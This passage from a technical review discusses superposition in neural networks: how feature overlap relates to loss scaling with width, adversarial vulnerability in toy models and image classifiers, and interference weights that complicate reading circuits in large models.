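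Training can hardly improve on this average. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for random directions. A bias and a ReLU can remove some of the interference, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this does not change the rate at which the loss falls. Guo and colleagues' formula for very sparse features also contains the factor 1/m.

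Liu and colleagues tested the argument in the ReLU output model with 10,240 features, between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (m), and an average of one active feature per input. They controlled superposition through weight decay. With ordinary decay, the model stored roughly the m most common features and dropped the others. With negative decay, which pushes every feature direction towards length 1, it stored every feature, and the loss fell as a power of m with an exponent close to the predicted −1. The exponent was −1.01 when feature frequency fell exponentially from the most common feature to the rarest, −1.0 when it fell as a power law and −0.89 when it fell linearly.

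The rule fails if the model drops features instead of letting them overlap. The loss then comes almost entirely from the dropped features and is proportional to their total frequency. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1 and a very long list of features, this total falls with the width m as m^(−(α − 1)). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

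Very uneven frequencies also change the result, even when the model stores every feature. In models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the loss fell as m^(−a), where a was approximately

max{1, 2(α − 1)}.

The loss therefore fell faster than 1/m once α exceeded 1.5. According to Liu and colleagues, about m²/2 common features can keep their overlaps near 1/√m, while the rest crowd together. The total frequency of the crowded features falls as m^(−2(α − 1)). However, if the loss were the sum of the contributions from these two groups, the contribution that falls more slowly would dominate in wide models, and a would be the smaller of 1 and 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues present the formula for a as an observation and could not derive it from the model.

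### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on language models by examining the output layer. This layer multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examines four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions. Their output matrices have one row per token, and none of the rows has shrunk to zero, so in this sense the models store every token. Token frequency follows a power law with exponent α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the model dimension.

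The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were noisy. For the loss, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀.

They used the same C and a for all the models, and a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset. L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, including the uncertainty of language itself. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived a = 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for another family, the Chinchilla models.

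The toy model minimises squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy, so comparing them requires a further argument. Suppose the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's row. The loss then depends on the sum of e^z over all the wrong tokens, where z is the score a wrong token gets from its row's overlap with the correct token's row. For small z, e^z is approximately 1 + z + z²/2. Liu and colleagues argue that the sum of the z terms depends on the language, not on the width m. The squared overlaps are then the main part of the loss that changes with m.

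The argument makes the prediction plausible for the output layer, but the measured overlaps are weak evidence for it, because random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. An exponent near 1 can also have other causes. Liu and colleagues cite another toy model in which the loss falls in inverse proportion to width because many parameters do the same job with independent noise, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task requires.

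The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues suppose that the loss from the intermediate layers falls at a similar rate, but they do not know its formula. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports one interpretation of the output layer but does not show why the whole network's loss falls.

A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in language models of the same width. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition to make training more efficient, whereas researchers who want monosemantic neurons try to discourage it. They point to nGPT, a design that keeps vectors at length 1 and trains faster than standard models, but this does not show that superposition causes the speedup.

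### Width against depth

The size of a standard transformer is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so at a fixed number of parameters, doubling the width leaves room for only a quarter of the layers. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 152 combinations of size and shape, at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew approximately as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, so a model with 100 times as many parameters should be about 8 times as deep and 3.5 times as wide. A theory of the output layer cannot explain why the added depth helps.

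Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of overlap in the network as a whole. They calculated a score that is high when small changes to the input have large effects on the output and different changes have similar effects. Among models of equal size, the correlation between this score and the loss was at least 0.95 at sizes of 10 million parameters or more, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

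The score measures responses, not the number of features. Sun and colleagues calculated it for the small autoencoder that Henighan and colleagues had trained on a fixed set of examples, and found that the score and the loss peaked at the same training set size. With the largest training set, however, a model that ignored its input and always returned the average example had a slightly lower loss than the network and a score of zero. A low score therefore does not prove that a network has learned to separate its features.

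### How overlap helps an attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network err. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition could be one reason networks are vulnerable to these inputs. Output i of their autoencoder depends only on feature i unless there is superposition, in which case it also depends a little on every feature that overlaps with feature i. An attacker can change all of these features at once.

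For unit vectors, feature dimensionality determines the size of the effect. Before the bias and the ReLU, changing each feature j by δⱼ changes output i by Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)δⱼ. If the attacker can change the input by a total length of ε, the most effective choice is to make each δⱼ proportional to wᵢ·wⱼ. The squared change in the output is then

ε² Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² = ε²/Dᵢ.

A feature with its own dimension changes by ε², and one that occupies a fifth of a dimension changes by five times as much. Natural inputs rarely come close to this worst case, because they activate few features, and the interference from those features does not all act in the same direction.

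Elhage and colleagues attacked the ReLU output model by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests. Training the model on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input length. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

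### Attacks on a toy classifier

In the autoencoder, a successful attack only makes the reconstruction less accurate. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to study wrong answers. Each class has its own input numbers, which count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions and then computes a score for each of n classes. The experimenter can add up the evidence again after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

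When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions for them, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested. Stevinson and colleagues then varied the number of classes per dimension at two widths. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that the network classified correctly.

| Dimensions (m) | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
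|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded in the other test, because this measure also counts mistakes that the attack did not cause. Accuracy falls steeply in both rows as the number of classes per dimension rises. Five dimensions gave better results than two whenever classes had to share dimensions.

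As another control, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks that moved inputs between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged. Overlap is therefore enough to make this network vulnerable.

The attacks also pointed close to the direction that the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This supports the theory less than the controls do, because the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and in a linear network that gradient lies close to the predicted direction whether or not the classes overlap.

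The toy classifier offers an explanation for why attacks designed for one network often fool another. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs occurred together, 33% did. When the classes formed a cycle, like months, and neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Arrangements that differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps between classes, so the same change to the input works against both networks.

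### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Moving this layer's activation from one class towards another should also change the scores of the remaining classes, by amounts that depend on how their directions overlap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the predicted and actual changes in those scores had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On a similar set with 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. A high correlation is partly unavoidable in two dimensions because there are few ways to move from one class to another.

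The overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores, but not how often attacks would succeed. With two dimensions, the CIFAR-10 classifier classified 57.6% of unaltered images and 11.5% of attacked ones correctly, so it kept 20% of its accuracy under attack. With ten dimensions, the figures were 89.1% and 13.8%, so it kept 15%. Giving every class its own dimension therefore did not protect the classifier as it had protected the toy network. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, or the attacks may have used weaknesses unrelated to superposition.

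Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that vulnerability to attacks is not just a general weakness of small networks. As the layer became narrower, accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on attacked images stayed uniformly low. But the same result shows that a classifier can be highly vulnerable even when its output layer has room for every class. They themselves say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

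Overlap between classes can also arise without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay in a classifier with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions that captured 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, stronger weight decay reduced superposition because the model could drop its rarer features. But a classifier must produce a score for every class, so it has to fit all the classes into the remaining dimensions.

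### The case for a main cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, and argue that it could explain six known facts. For instance, the changes in an attacked image look like random noise, which makes sense if the attack uses many unrelated features that happen to overlap with its target. Networks trained to resist attacks are less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because they have to give up superposition and so store fewer features. They are also easier to interpret, as one would expect if their features overlap less. However, explaining known facts is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones.

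Gorton and Lewis tested cause and effect in both directions between superposition and vulnerability to attack, using the toy ReLU output model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. They therefore kept sparsity fixed and trained other models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension, and in a direct comparison of two models, the one trained on the mixture had about half as much interference on average.

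The models trained on attacks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, which could also explain the dip for opposite pairs. Counting features per dimension doesn't capture these differences.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a large image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the networks' activations. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that training against attacks removes fine detail from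 the activations, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

Attacked images also activated more autoencoder units. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 for a strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps, but only to 128 for a weaker, single-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks exploit interference between many features, but an autoencoder might also use extra units for other kinds of unusual images.

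### Conflicting feature counts

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training against attacks should reduce it in general. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by estimating how many features a layer uses. They fitted a sparse autoencoder and calculated each unit's share sᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

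exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

The estimate is 4 for four units with equal shares and about 1.2 for one unit with a 97% share and three with 1% each. In toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, it correlated at 0.94 with a reference value that Bereska and colleagues calculated from the true feature directions.

Training against attacks sometimes as much as doubled the number of features on tasks with two classes of images, but sometimes reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while those without it have to drop features.

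They also studied ResNet-18, the type of classifier Gorton and Lewis used, but trained it on CIFAR-10. After they trained it against attacks, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition, possibly because their networks were trained on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes.

The two measures may also disagree because one is the reconstruction error for a given number of active units, and the other is how evenly activation is spread over the units. Neither directly measures overlap between the network's own features. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, and recommend using them only to compare networks measured in the same way. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks become robust only by storing fewer features.

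### Connections that serve no purpose

A researcher who has found the features in two successive layers can use the weights between the layers to calculate the connection strength between each feature in the first and each feature in the second. If the features overlap, some of these strengths are only by-products of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

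The ReLU output model is a simple example. It should connect each feature only to its own output, but WᵀW also connects features that overlap. When red, green and blue form a triangle, the weight from red to the output for green is −½. This connection has no purpose, though someone reading the weights might conclude that the network uses red as evidence against green. If one could set all the −½ weights to zero, the network would reconstruct every mixture of colours exactly, including those it now gets wrong.

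Olah and colleagues trained this model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02, and considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and the value it would have in a network with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is real if setting it to zero raises the loss, and interference otherwise.

The definitions disagree when interference is useful. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps with reconstruction. Removing that connection would raise the loss, so the second definition counts it as real. The first definition counts it as interference, because a network with a dimension for every word could reconstruct "Christmas" without "December".

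When Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* had reported similar patterns in a one-layer language model, in the weights that connect autoencoder features to output tokens. This resemblance is the main evidence that interference weights occur in language models, because nobody has a list of the connections a language model needs.

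In the simple toy model, looking for large weights is enough to find most of the real ones. This does not work for the language model, where a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, has some real weights that are no larger than its interference weights. To reproduce the problem, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features and 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a fixed matrix of connections and v is a constant. This network had to learn real connections of many strengths, including weak ones, and their sizes overlapped with those of the interference weights.

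### Reading the circuits of a large model

Both definitions of interference require too much computation for a large model. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion pairs of features between them. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features and may eventually need billions. On the toy model, they tested measures that need less computation, such as the size of a weight, how often it has an effect and its average effect. These measures were more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

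Anthropic's researchers have partly avoided the problem by using attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one input led to the output. But explaining one output gives them little information about what the model will do with other inputs. To describe how a model behaves in general, they need a map of connections that holds for all inputs, and Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to making one.

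Whether such a map can safely omit interference weights depends on the question. They matter for predicting how a model responds to an attack, since the attacker may rely on these connections. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore them when studying whether a model is aligned, but they are not fully convinced and ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary. The two questions are also harder to separate if an attacker can use interference to trigger harmful behaviour.

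Separating the two kinds of weights may take more than subtracting noise. Suppose a network stores two features as opposites in one dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but a network with room for both features would use two separate weights of 2. Adding those two weights would give 4 instead of the correct 2. In other arrangements, features may share only part of a weight, which makes them harder to separate.

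As a next step, Olah and colleagues suggest applying the definitions that are harder to use to a small sample of weights in a real model, to see whether the easier guides still work there.
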